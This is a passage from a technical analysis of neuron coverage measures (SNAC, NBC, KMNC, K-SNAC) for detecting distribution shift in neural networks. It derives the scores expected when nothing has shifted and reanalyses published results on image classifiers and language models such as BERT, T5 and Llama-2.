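where the program computes both from the neuron's pre-activations over the training set. (This k is a multiplier and has nothing to do with the k sections of KMNC.) The K-SNAC score is the share of neurons whose threshold at least one test input passes. If the pre-activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, then k = 1.645 puts 95% of them below the threshold and k = 2.326 puts 99% below it. The program needs only two running totals per neuron, the sum of the activations and the sum of their squares.

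One bad input barely changes a threshold computed from the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 over 60,000 images, so its 99% threshold is about 2.86. If one image gives 9 instead of 1, the threshold rises by about 0.002.

Woo and colleagues tested this on 36 networks. They used three LeNet versions on handwritten digits and three sizes of ResNet on each of three image datasets. They trained each of these 12 combinations three times, once on ordinary images and twice with adversarial images mixed in. (They report nine networks trained only on ordinary images, but they use 12 in their calculations.) They then computed the measures on test sets of 1,000 to 10,000 images for the networks trained only on ordinary images, and of up to 20,000 ordinary and adversarial images for the others, which gave 600 sets of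 scores.

SNAC and NBC had a correlation of 0.97 with test-set size, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. For K-SNAC, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.20 at the two thresholds. Woo and colleagues conclude that K-SNAC is a more stable measure. K-SNAC also correlated strongly (0.78 and 0.75) with a measure based on NAC, a method for handling unfamiliar inputs that a later section describes.

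The low correlation with size may have a less flattering explanation. If 1% of ordinary inputs pass a neuron's threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does is 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 99.996%. Almost every neuron is already covered at the smallest test size Woo and colleagues used, so adding images has nothing left to change. The table gives the coverage to expect from unshifted data if the pre-activations are Gaussian and the inputs independent:

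| Multiplier k | Share of inputs above threshold | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.645 | 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3.81 | 0.007% | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |

With a threshold high enough to leave room for change, K-SNAC also depends on test size, because it uses yes-or-no marks at any threshold. Woo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the right k may depend on test size and that there is no theory for choosing it.

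If the scores are close to their maximum, they may mostly measure how many neurons have activations far from Gaussian. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation is 1 for 80% of inputs and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its 95% threshold is about 1.46, which no ordinary input reaches. The number of such neurons is a property of the network and would stay much the same across test sets. Woo and colleagues report correlations but not the K-SNAC scores, so readers can't check how close to the maximum they were. A score that stays near its maximum on ordinary data would be useless for detecting shift, since shifted data couldn't raise it much.

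They also seem to read the robustness results backwards. K-SNAC had correlations between −0.58 and −0.75 with three versions of a score called CLEVER, and they take this to mean that networks with higher K-SNAC are more robust against adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, which estimates a size below which no change to an input can alter the network's answer. The estimate is the gap between the scores of the chosen class and a rival class, divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink nearby (the local Lipschitz constant). If the gap is 2 and can shrink by at most 4 per unit of change, any change smaller than 0.5 is safe. If it can shrink by 8 per unit, the safe distance falls to 0.25.

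A higher CLEVER score therefore means a more robust network. Weng and colleagues found that networks with added defences scored higher, and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, interprets the score the same way. The negative correlation means that networks with higher K-SNAC tended to be less robust. Consistent with this, Woo and colleagues also found that K-SNAC rose with the global Lipschitz constant (0.58 and 0.54) and with loss sensitivity (0.57 and 0.53). Networks with high values of either tend to be easier to fool.

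The 600 points are also weaker evidence than 600 independent points would be, because a network's global Lipschitz constant is the same at all 10 or 20 test sizes. The correlation is effectively based on 36 networks. Woo and colleagues say they have not shown that K-SNAC helps find faults or detect unfamiliar inputs.

### When the training data are out of reach

Profiling needs the training data, so it is often impossible for large language models. Developers rarely publish the full training text, and running all of it through the model again would take too much compute. Ren and colleagues used samples of 1,000 and 5,000 inputs in their experiments and describe the choice as a subjective trade-off between stability and compute. They want future work to find a small subset that represents the whole dataset.

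Their models also had more than one training set. They took models already trained by others on large amounts of general text, added layers for specific tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, and trained them further on those tasks. If the ranges are recorded only on news stories, a test set of recipes might produce many out-of-range activations, even though the original training data included many recipes.

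In such cases, the profiling set is a reference sample, and the scores measure how far the test set is from that sample. A company that wants to know whether this month's customer messages differ from last month's can use last month's as the reference and doesn't need the training data. But if the question is whether the model was trained on inputs like these, a high score is weak evidence, because the reference sample may have left out something common in training. A low score is reliable only to the extent that the reference sample matches the training data. If both the reference sample and the test set contain a kind of text that the training data lacked, that text will score low even though the model wasn't trained on it.

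Sample size also matters. Ren and colleagues' unaltered test sets of 5,000 texts had NBC and SNAC values between 45% and 50% on the classification tasks. Chance alone would produce values close to these if the profiling set also had 5,000 texts, as the next section shows, even though they look like a sign of severe shift.

### Access to the network's internals

A tester also needs access to the network's internal activations, not just its inputs and outputs. With the later MindSpore code, the tester has to add a recording instruction to the network's program at each layer to be measured, and the code stops with an error if there are no such instructions. Ren and colleagues could only study models with public weights, such as BERT, T5 and Llama.

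Customers who use a model over the internet usually can't record its activations, so only the developer can compute the scores. An outside tester could instead run the training and test inputs through an open model. This can show that the two sets differ, but the ranges come from the open model and may miss differences that matter to the closed one.

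## What values to expect when nothing has shifted

Even when the test and training data come from the same source, some neurons' activations go past an end of their training range, and some sections of those ranges stay empty. How often each happens depends heavily on the sizes of the two sets, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what sets of those sizes would give with no shift. This no-shift baseline has a simple formula for NBC and SNAC. For KMNC, it also depends on how each neuron's activations spread over its range.

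### Upper ends

Take one neuron. Assume that the n profiling inputs and the m test inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and that no two activations are equal. Put all n + m activations in a single list. Nothing distinguishes the two kinds of input except the pile the tester put them in, so the largest activation is equally likely to come from any of the n + m inputs. If it comes from a test input, that input passes the neuron's upper end. If it comes from a profiling input, it is the recorded high, and no test input passes it. So:

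chance that a test set passes a neuron's upper end = m / (n + m)

With three profiling inputs and one test input, for example, the chance is 1/4.

SNAC averages these yes-or-no results over all neurons, so its expected value is also m / (n + m). This holds even if the neurons are related, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Woo and colleagues treat this formula as an approximation when arguing against SNAC, but it is exact under the assumptions above. The shape of the activation distribution doesn't matter, so a neuron with a bell-shaped distribution has the same chance of a yes as one with two separate humps.

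| Profiling inputs (n) | Test inputs (m) | Expected SNAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 60,000 | 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 60,000 | 20,000 | 25% |
| 1,400,000 | 5,000 | 0.36% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

Woo and colleagues conclude that SNAC is usually very low on unshifted data, because training sets are usually much larger than test sets. This is true for 1.4 million training images and 5,000 test images, but not for the standard handwritten digits, where one neuron in seven should exceed its training maximum by chance. If Ren and colleagues profiled as many texts as they tested, the 50% row explains the scores they measured on ordinary text.

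The formula applies only when the upper limit is the highest recorded activation. If the tester widens the range by some multiple of the standard deviation, the chance of exceeding the new limit depends on how quickly the neuron's activations become rarer at high values, and no general formula exists.

### Lower ends and ties

The same argument applies to the smallest activation, so without ties the expected NBC is also m / (n + m). The Llama-2 results fit this, since the test texts went past about 45% of the upper ends of the training ranges and about 45% of the lower ends.

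ReLU networks break the no-ties assumption because a neuron outputs exactly zero whenever it is off. If even one profiling input switches a neuron off, no test input can fall below its range. With 60,000 profiling inputs and 10,000 test inputs, a neuron that is never off has a 14.3% chance that some test input falls below its range. The chance drops to about 10% if the neuron is off for one input in 60,000, and to about 0.2% if it is off for one in 10,000. In a network where nearly every neuron is sometimes off, the NBC baseline is therefore about half the SNAC baseline, or 7.1% here. Ma and colleagues also attribute their lower NBC scores to ReLU. They measured 9.1% for LeNet-4 and 8.6% for LeNet-5, a little above half the SNAC baseline, because a few neurons in each network did fall below their lows.

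Ties at the top are less common but also lower the baseline. A dead neuron, which outputs 0 for every input, has a high of 0 that ordinary data never exceeds. If a tenth of the neurons are dead, the expected SNAC falls by a tenth. Softmax outputs can also tie, since the computer may round several outputs very close to 1 to exactly 1.

### Sections reached

For KMNC, let p<sub>i</sub> be the chance that one input lands in section i of a neuron's range. The input misses the section with probability 1 − p<sub>i</sub>, and all m independent test inputs miss it with probability (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>m</sup>. The chance that at least one reaches it is 1 minus that. Averaging over the k sections gives the neuron's expected coverage:

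expected KMNC = (1/k) × the sum over all sections of [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>m</sup>]

The network's expected KMNC is the average of this over its neurons.

The simplest case is a neuron whose activations are spread evenly, so every p<sub>i</sub> is 1/k. With k = 10,000 and m = 10,000, the expected coverage is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%. Coverage would reach its maximum of m/k, here 100%, only if every image landed in a different section, but random images often land in sections that others have already reached.

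Expected coverage is highest when a neuron's activations are spread evenly across its sections. Adding probability to a section raises expected coverage less if inputs already reach that section often, so moving probability from rarely reached sections to frequently reached ones always lowers the total. Suppose a ReLU neuron is off for 60% of inputs, which all land in its first section, and the other 40% are spread evenly over the remaining sections. Its expected coverage is about 33%, compared with 63% for an even spread.

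Activations usually cluster in part of the range, and a few extreme inputs set its ends. In a bell curve, the largest of 60,000 values is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, but 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of it. More than half the sections therefore cover values that few inputs produce. The table shows the scores expected if activations were evenly spread or bell-shaped, alongside Ma and colleagues' scores on ordinary test images. For the ImageNet photographs, the bell-curve figure assumes a profile of 1.4 million images.

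| Test set | k | Even spread | Bell curve | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 digits | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 66% | 64.5% to 70.4% |
| 10,000 digits | 10,000 | 63% | 41% | 37.2% to 39.7% |
| 5,000 photographs | 1,000 | 99% | 53% | 32.2% and 43.0% |
| 5,000 photographs | 10,000 | 39% | 28% | 13.5% and 22.8% |

The digit scores are close to what neurons with bell-shaped activations would give with no shift. Another 10,000 digits from the same source would probably also have a KMNC of about 37%, so that score is not in itself a sign of shift, even though Ma and colleagues remark on their website that the data still miss much of the main functional region. The photograph scores are lower than bell-shaped activations would give, which would happen if the activations in these larger networks are more lopsided. Those scores are not evidence of shift unless the tester knows the real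 shape of the activations.

### Published scores on ordinary test data

Several papers report SNAC for the standard test sets that accompany their training sets, so there should be no shift. None of the four papers below compares its scores with the formula, but they report enough about set sizes to apply it. MNIST, the digit dataset, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

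| Study | Data | Networks | Formula | Measured SNAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | Digits | LeNet-1, -4, -5 | 14.3% | 38.5%, 13.5%, 14.9% |
| *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* | Digits | LeNet-1, -4, -5 | 14.3% | 3.6%, 5.4%, 6.2% |
| Usman and colleagues | Digits | LeNet-1, -5 | 14.3% | 0.9%, 1.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet | 16.7% | 0%, 0.5%, 0% |
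| Yuan and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet | 0.5% | 0.14%, 0.13%, 0.15% |
| Ma and colleagues | ImageNet | VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 0.36% | 4.6%, 4.7% |

Two of Ma and colleagues' digit networks match the formula almost exactly. For LeNet-4, the formula gives 21 of 148 neurons above their training highs, and they found 20. For LeNet-5, it gives 38 of 268, and they found 40. They took these scores as a sign that the test data reach some corner cases and that testers should try to reach more. But any other 10,000 digits from the same source would be expected to give similar scores, so the scores are almost no evidence about this particular test set. LeNet-1 is the exception, with 20 of its 52 neurons above their highs where the formula gives 7.

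If Ma and colleagues profiled all 1.4 million training images, the ImageNet scores are about 13 times the formula's value. They state that they profiled all 60,000 digits, but they don't say how many ImageNet images they profiled. A smaller profile would explain the scores, since with 100,000 images, or 100 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the formula gives 4.8%, very close to both 4.6% and 4.7%. The scores could also come from a real difference between the training and test photographs, or in how the software prepared them. The smaller profile seems more likely, because a real difference would probably affect two such different networks by different amounts. But that is a guess from two numbers, and only the original profiling code could settle it.

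The other studies fall below the formula, sometimes by a lot. On CIFAR-10, it gives about 4,400 of the 26,570 neurons that Yuan and colleagues count in ResNet-50, and they found none. (For ImageNet, their counts of distinct activation patterns imply about 5,000 test images, though their dataset table lists 50,000. With 50,000, the formula would give 4.8%.)

One possible reason is that the profiling images and the test images are not interchangeable. Training adjusts the weights to fit the profiling images, so those images may produce more extreme activations than new images from the same source. The profiling run may also have included altered copies of the training images. Developers often flip and crop training images at random to get more variety, and doing so during profiling would widen the ranges. Differences in the code could also account for some of the gap. Whatever the cause, a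 tester who took 16.7% as the baseline for these networks would have mistaken a SNAC of 10% for an unusually close match to the training data, when ordinary photographs score near 0.

### Size and content

The formula explains the correlation of 0.97 that Woo and colleagues found between test-set size and both SNAC and NBC. For a profile of 60,000 images and the ten test sizes they used for their ordinary networks, from 1,000 to 10,000, the formula alone gives values that rise almost linearly with test-set size, with a correlation above 0.99.

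Because size alone changes the scores this much, it is hard to learn anything from experiments in which the test set grows, as it did when Ma and colleagues added adversarial images. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) attributes the rise in most coverage measures to increasing diversity, but each step also enlarged the original test set by adding a batch of altered inputs.

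Yuan and colleagues tried to separate the two. They picked 100 test images at random and made noisy copies of them, with the noise weak enough to preserve the images' appearance. One set had as many copies as the full test set had images, and another had ten times as many. They reasoned that a good measure should score the real test set highest, since both artificial sets contain only 100 different pictures. Here are the CIFAR-10 results in percent, where KMNC is the increase over what the training data already covered:

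| Network | Measure | 10,000 real images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | SNAC | 0 | 0.97 | 2.62 |
| VGG-16 | SNAC | 0.53 | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| MobileNet | SNAC | 0 | 1.41 | 2.37 |
| ResNet-50 | KMNC, k = 100 | 8.52 | 26.96 | 28.37 |
| VGG-16 | KMNC, k = 100 | 7.54 | 45.25 | 45.60 |
| MobileNet | KMNC, k = 100 | 4.81 | 10.02 | 10.19 |

In these CIFAR-10 rows, the noise mattered more than the quantity of data. Ten times as many copies raised SNAC by a factor of 1.1 to 2.7 and barely changed KMNC, while replacing real images with the same number of noisy ones changed KMNC much more in every network. These results don't fit very well with their conclusion that existing measures respond more to the quantity of data than to its diversity, though that conclusion does fit the general pattern over all the measures they tested, in which the largest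 set usually scored highest.

The formula explains why the number of test inputs had so little effect. It gives 66.7% for 100,000 independent photographs and 16.7% for 10,000, but 100,000 copies of 100 photographs are far from independent. Video frames and several scans of one patient have the same problem. Such a test set contains less new material than its size suggests, so the true baseline is lower than m / (n + m).

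Kim and colleagues object to the experiment on other grounds, arguing that coverage is not the same as diversity and that noisy copies of a few images can produce varied activations even if they look alike to a person. They compared histograms of activations on CIFAR-10 using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images had a divergence of 0.00006 from the full test set. When all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar activations, the divergence was 0.011, almost 200 times larger. So the activations from Yuan and colleagues' copies of random images may have been about as varied as those from the real test set.

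When test size is fixed, the link between coverage and diversity is weak in one study and fairly strong in another. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared image subsets of equal size and found no significant correlation between coverage and how different the images were from one another in 159 of 175 configurations. Ren and colleagues, working with language models, found that coverage rose when the inputs were more widely spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and when the categories were better balanced in 30 of 33. Their configurations include several coverage measures, so we can't tell from these counts how well any one of the three range measures did. These results suggest that test size determines the general level of the score on ordinary data, but that content can still change it substantially.

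### Comparing different networks

Published scores suggest that coverage is not comparable between networks, even though the formula for SNAC gives every network the same baseline for the same n and m. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* examined whether coverage is related to depth in ten networks with 5 to 54 layers. It tested each network on 10,000 test images, using digits for the LeNets and CIFAR-10 for the VGG and ResNet networks. At k = 10,000, KMNC ranged from 24.5% in LeNet-5 to 68.5% in the 13-layer VGG.

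Coverage doesn't change consistently with depth. At k = 1,000, the paper's KMNC scores for LeNets with five, six and seven layers are 60.2%, 54.3% and 59.1%, although it concludes that KMNC falls as LeNet gets deeper. SNAC rises with depth in the paper's LeNets (3.6%, 5.4%, 6.2%), but in Ma and colleagues' LeNets the shallowest has by far the highest score. Comparing the LeNets with the larger networks doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the datasets differ too.

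The VGG score of 68.5% is also odd because, with 10,000 independent test images and 10,000 sections, the expected KMNC can't exceed 63% for any distribution of activations. Random variation is too small to explain the excess, since it amounts to only a fraction of a percentage point for a single neuron. The most likely explanation is that the code recorded several activations per image for some neurons, for example one for each position in a channel. That would make the effective m larger than 10,000, and the score would not be comparable with one from code that averages each channel.

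The paper's boundary scores have a similar problem. It reports an NBC of 0.87% and a SNAC of 3.57% for the same LeNet-1. NBC can't be less than half of SNAC under either published formula, so at least one score must come from a different calculation.

Even the same network can give different SNAC scores. For LeNet-5, the depth study and Usman and colleagues report the same KMNC value as each other at k = 10 and again at k = 1,000, which suggests that they used the same trained network and ranges. Yet their SNAC values are 6.2% and 1.2%, respectively. A tester should therefore compare SNAC scores only when they come from the same network, profile and code.

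### How far a score can stray by chance

The baseline is an average, so a single unshifted test set can score above or below it. If LeNet-1's 52 neurons were independent and each had a 14.3% chance of counting toward the score, the standard deviation would be 4.9 percentage points. The measured 38.5% would then be five standard deviations above the baseline, which would practically rule out chance.

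But neurons are not separate coin tosses. Neurons in a layer process the same input and often rise and fall together, as Yuan and colleagues show by plotting pairs of them. One digit drawn with an unusually thick pen might push a dozen neurons over their highs at once, and a test set without such a digit might push none. If the yes-or-no marks of two neurons have an average correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of SNAC for a network with N neurons and baseline p is:

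standard deviation = √( p(1 − p) / N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] )

With ρ = 0.1, LeNet-1's standard deviation rises from 4.9 to 12 percentage points, which puts 38.5% only two standard deviations above the baseline. Chance becomes a more plausible explanation, but nine neurons went more than one standard deviation past their highs, which still suggests some kind of mismatch.

A larger network doesn't reduce the spread much. With ResNet-50's 94,059 neurons and the same p, independent marks would give a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. With ρ = 0.1 it is 11 points, and adding more neurons would not lower it. An error bar that treats neurons as independent can therefore be a hundred times too narrow. Nobody has published typical values of ρ for these measures, and it probably varies a lot between networks.

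### Measuring the baseline directly

The tester can avoid all of these assumptions by measuring the no-shift scores on real data from the same source as the training set. The developers must set this data aside before training so that the network is never fitted to it.

1. Profile the network on the training data, exactly as for the real test.
2. Draw a random subset of m inputs from the held-out data, where m is the size of the test set, and compute its KMNC, NBC and SNAC.
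3. Repeat this many times, say 1,000, with a new subset each time.
4. Compute the same scores for the test set, with the same code, and see where they fall among the 1,000.

If the middle 95% of the subsets have a SNAC between 9% and 21%, a test set at 16% is unremarkable, but one at 30% is unusually high. To estimate the chance that an unshifted test set would score at least as high as the one being tested, we count the subsets that score at least that high, add 1, and divide by 1,001. If there are 4 such subsets, the estimate is 5/1,001, or about 0.5%.

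A SNAC far below the values for the held-out subsets is also unusual, and could mean that the test images are fainter or less varied than the training images, or that many are near-copies of training images. KMNC can also depart from its baseline in either direction. A tester who checks for both unusually high and unusually low values should double the chance computed above.

Measuring coverage on different subsets of the held-out data takes little more computing than a single test, because the network needs to process each held-out input only once. The tester records which ends of the activation ranges each input goes beyond and which sections of the ranges it reaches, then combines these records for each subset.

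The subsets must not come from the profiling set, because they would always score 0 on NBC and SNAC and make any real test set look shifted. Sampling with replacement also makes the baseline too low, because repeated inputs add no coverage. Drawing 10,000 times from 10,000 inputs gives only about 6,300 different ones.

The held-out set should be several times larger than m. If it has 12,000 inputs and each subset has 10,000, any two subsets share at least 8,000, so their scores will be more alike than those of separate test sets, and the tester would report shift too often. When data are scarce, it is better to use a smaller m and score random subsets of the test set in the same way. With 1,000 inputs instead of 10,000, the digit baseline for SNAC falls from 14.3% to 1.6%, and the held-out subsets overlap much less.

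If the test inputs come in groups, the held-out subsets should be grouped the same way. Ten thousand frames from 20 car journeys are far less varied than 10,000 frames from separate journeys. A fair comparison uses subsets that each contain 20 held-out journeys, so that the baseline includes the ordinary variation between journeys.

The tester could also record the ranges on held-out data instead of the training data, using one part for profiling and another for the subsets. The network was fitted to neither part, so profiling and test inputs are interchangeable when nothing has shifted, and the expected SNAC is exactly m / (n + m), apart from ties. But n is then smaller, which raises the baseline and leaves less room for a shift to raise the score. With 10,000 held-out inputs for profiling and 10,000 test inputs, on average half the neurons would exceed their highs by chance.

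## What low and high values say about closeness to the training data

The no-shift formula supports Ma and colleagues' claim that inputs like the training data rarely leave a neuron's training range, at least for one input at a time. When the network has been profiled on 60,000 digits, a new digit from the same source has a 1 in 60,001 chance of exceeding the upper end of any particular neuron's range. Across LeNet-5's 268 neurons, fewer than one new digit in 200 should exceed the upper end of at least one neuron's range.

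Inputs that rarely leave the training activation range aren't necessarily similar to the training data. Several kinds of shifted data would also have a low NBC or SNAC, which weakens a low score as evidence of closeness.

### Unfamiliar inputs that activate neurons weakly

In a ReLU network, NBC and SNAC respond mostly to unusually strong activations, but unfamiliar inputs often produce weak ones. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared how the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 responded to CIFAR-10 images and to photographs of textures. The CIFAR-10 images gave higher activations on average, and the gap was larger for the highest value in each channel's grid than for the grid's average. A plausible reason is that a channel that responds to wheels or ears has little to respond to in a photograph of knitted wool.

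Hassan and colleagues use this gap to pick out unfamiliar images. For SNAC, though, the gap is in the wrong direction, because weak activations stay below the recorded highs. A test set of only textures could therefore score below the no-shift baseline, even though it contains none of the objects the network learned to recognise.

Other unfamiliar images do produce strong activations. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) measured the feature norm, which is the overall size of an input's activations in a late layer (the square root of the sum of their squares). Natural photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes tended to have larger norms than ImageNet photographs. But some unfamiliar images that ought to be easy to detect had fairly small norms in most of the networks. In one of the paper's experiments, shrinking the activations of unfamiliar images to half their original size made the distance-based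 detector under study accept every image as familiar. It still did so when all the activations were zero.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, which is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, that guess would be roughly 50% for each, which is well inside the range of ordinary outputs. The finding is about predictions, not hidden neurons, but it is another reason not to assume that strange inputs produce extreme values.

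### Reading KMNC and the boundary measures together

NBC and SNAC can't distinguish a test set that resembles the training data from one that covers only a small part of it, because activations from both stay within the training ranges. KMNC often can, because the narrower test set leaves more sections empty. The table gives the most natural interpretation of each combination of values. "Near", "above" and "below" are relative to the no-shift values for the same n, m and k, preferably measured on held-out data.

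| | NBC and SNAC near or below baseline | NBC and SNAC above baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KMNC near baseline | Similar data, or a shift that hardly changes how widely each neuron's activations spread | A wider test set, which fills the usual part of the range and also passes its ends |
| KMNC below baseline | A narrower or repetitive test set | A displaced test set, whose activations crowd towards an end of the range and go past it |

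KMNC can also rise above the baseline, usually because the test activations are more spread out than the training activations. If SNAC is also high, the test set is more likely to be wider than the training data.

A test set's KMNC should be compared with that of sets of the same size, m, because a small test set has a low KMNC however varied it is. Kim and colleagues grouped the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into 40 clusters and took one image from each. These 40 images were as diverse as the whole set by a measure that counts how many clusters a test set reaches, but with k = 1,000 they couldn't reach more than 4% of the sections. Their KMNC might well be high compared with that of other sets of 40 images.

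Kim and colleagues also point out that a very diverse test set can have low coverage if it consists mostly of corner cases and leaves out ordinary ones. This can produce a low KMNC and a high SNAC. Such a set is far from the training data as a whole, but a safety engineer may have built it that way on purpose.

### One neuron in numbers

The readings in the table are only approximate, as a single neuron with known activation distributions shows. Suppose its activations on the training data follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 60,000 profiling inputs, a reasonable value for the upper end of its range is 4.15, which an activation exceeds on average once in 60,000 inputs. By symmetry, the lower end is about −4.15.

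If one test input passes the upper end with probability q, then

chance that at least one of m test inputs passes it = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>m</sup>

The table shows this for 10,000 test inputs from six bell-curve distributions, along with the expected KMNC for this neuron with k = 1,000.

| Test activations | Chance for one input (q) | Chance for 10,000 inputs | Expected KMNC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
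| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (no shift) | 1 in 60,000 | 15% | 68% |
| Mean 0.25, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 21,000 | 38% | 68% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 1,200 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.25 | 1 in 2,200 | 99% | 82% |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 8 | over 99.9% | 48% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 1 in 7 billion | 1 in 700,000 | 37% |

(The no-shift chance is 15% and not the formula's 14.3% because the example fixes the upper end at one value, while the formula averages over all the values it might take. The KMNC figures are slightly higher than the earlier ones for bell curves for a similar reason.)

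If a neuron's mean activation rises by one standard deviation, some test input will almost certainly exceed the upper end of its training range. If the spread also halves, this almost never happens, because the upper end is then 6.3 of the new standard deviations above the new mean. Exceeding it is far less likely than if nothing had shifted, so SNAC would suggest an unusually close match to the training data, even though a plot of the two sets of activations would clearly show the difference.

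Not passing the upper end can therefore be evidence for a shift, because it happens 85% of the time with no shift and almost always with the narrower distribution. One neuron is weak evidence, but if ten independent neurons like this one all stayed below their upper ends, this would favour the narrower distribution over no shift by about five to one. KMNC does detect this shift, falling from 68% to 37%.

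KMNC hardly changes under the one-standard-deviation shift that SNAC easily detects. The training range is 8.3 standard deviations wide and the test activations fill fewer than six of them, so they can shift by one standard deviation and still cover about as many sections. KMNC mostly measures how widely activations spread, not where they are. A moderately displaced test set therefore has a normal KMNC and a high SNAC, which the four-way table classifies as a wider set. KMNC drops far enough to indicate displacement only after a shift of about three standard deviations.

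Small shifts are harder to detect. A shift of 0.25 raises the chance of passing the upper end from 15% to 38%. If every neuron in a large network shifted this way, SNAC would average about 32%, against a baseline of 14.3%. But if the neurons' yes-or-no marks had an average correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of SNAC would be about 11 percentage points. The score would then typically be only about 1.6 standard deviations above the baseline, which isn't enough to rule out chance.

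The size of the test set matters too. With 1,000 test inputs instead of 10,000, the one-standard-deviation shift takes the neuron past the upper end of its range only 56% of the time, against 1.7% with no shift. A larger profiling set pushes the upper end outwards, which makes shifts harder to catch but also lowers the no-shift chance. With 1.4 million profiling inputs and 5,000 test inputs, the same shift takes the neuron past the upper end 28% of the time, against 0.36% with no shift, so the chance is smaller but its ratio to the no-shift chance is much larger.

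The direction of the shift also matters. If the mean falls by 0.25 instead of rising, the chance of passing the upper end drops from 15% to 5%, and the chance of passing the lower end rises to 38%. SNAC therefore falls and gives no warning of the shift. NBC averages the two chances and gives about 22% whichever way the mean moves, so it is the safer measure for neurons that can pass either end. In a ReLU network, where most neurons can't pass their lower ends, NBC does little to detect a downward shift.

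### Missing classes and changed proportions

Narrow test sets are common because test data often cover only some of the situations in the training set. Changes in class proportions have a similar effect, and the no-shift formula shows how they can cancel out.

Suppose the flu detector's training set has 60,000 patients, 20,000 of them with flu, and its summer test set has 10,000 patients, 200 of them with flu. Some neurons respond most strongly to signs of flu, so their highest activations all come from flu patients. Only those patients affect the chance that any test activation passes the upper end of the training range, which is 200 / (20,000 + 200), or about 1%. For neurons that respond most strongly to healthy patients, the chance is 9,800 / (40,000 + 9,800), or about 20%.

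With no shift, both kinds of neuron would have had a 14.3% chance. If 70% of the neurons are of the healthy kind, the expected SNAC in summer is 14.1%, almost the same as without a shift, even though the share of flu patients has fallen from one in three to one in fifty. The neurons that pass their upper ends more often offset those that pass them less often. Real neurons aren't so neatly divided, but some cancelling is likely whenever a shift only changes proportions.

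Ren and colleagues ran experiments on language models that show the blind spot directly, though they were asking whether coverage reflects diversity. In one, they compared 5,000 texts from a single class with 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. In another, they compared 5,000 varied texts with 5,000 near-copies, made by slightly altering a small subset of the texts again and again. All the unaltered texts were ones that the model had classified correctly. The results, in percent, are averages over several text classification tasks, with k = 100 for KMNC:

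| Test set of 5,000 texts | SNAC, Llama-2 | SNAC, BERT | SNAC, T5 | KMNC, Llama-2 | KMNC, BERT | KMNC, T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes | 45.1 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 87.5 | 93.0 | 87.3 |
| One class | 32.7 | 42.4 | 36.6 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 79.4 |
| Varied texts | 45.1 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 87.5 | 93.0 | 87.3 |
| Near-copies | 26.5 | 32.4 | 26.4 | 77.8 | 85.9 | 77.8 |

Low SNAC does not necessarily mean that a test set is close to the training data. The one-class sets and the near-copies had the lower SNAC in every model, so ranking by low SNAC would have made them the best matches to the training data. But giving a news classifier only sports stories is an extreme form of label shift. KMNC was lower as well, so these sets belong in the "narrower or repetitive" cell of the four-way table.

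If the profiling set had 5,000 texts, the no-shift formula implies that about 1,800 independent texts would give a SNAC of 26.5%. Llama-2's 5,000 near-copies therefore gave the same SNAC as a varied set a little over a third of the size. When Ren and colleagues made a larger set of near-copies, Llama-2's SNAC rose to 36.4%, still below that of the 5,000 varied texts. The gap was similar on text-generation tasks, where Llama-2's SNAC was 20.7% for near-copies and 36.4% for varied texts.

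The exact numbers call for some caution because the two-class scores match those of the varied set to three decimal places almost everywhere. This would be expected for the film reviews and question pairs, which have only two classes, but the news dataset has four classes and the sentence-pair dataset has three. A set drawn from two of four classes shouldn't score exactly the same as a balanced set of all four. Ren and colleagues may have reused the varied-set scores. If so, the comparison is between one class and all the classes, which is still a fair test of the blind spot.

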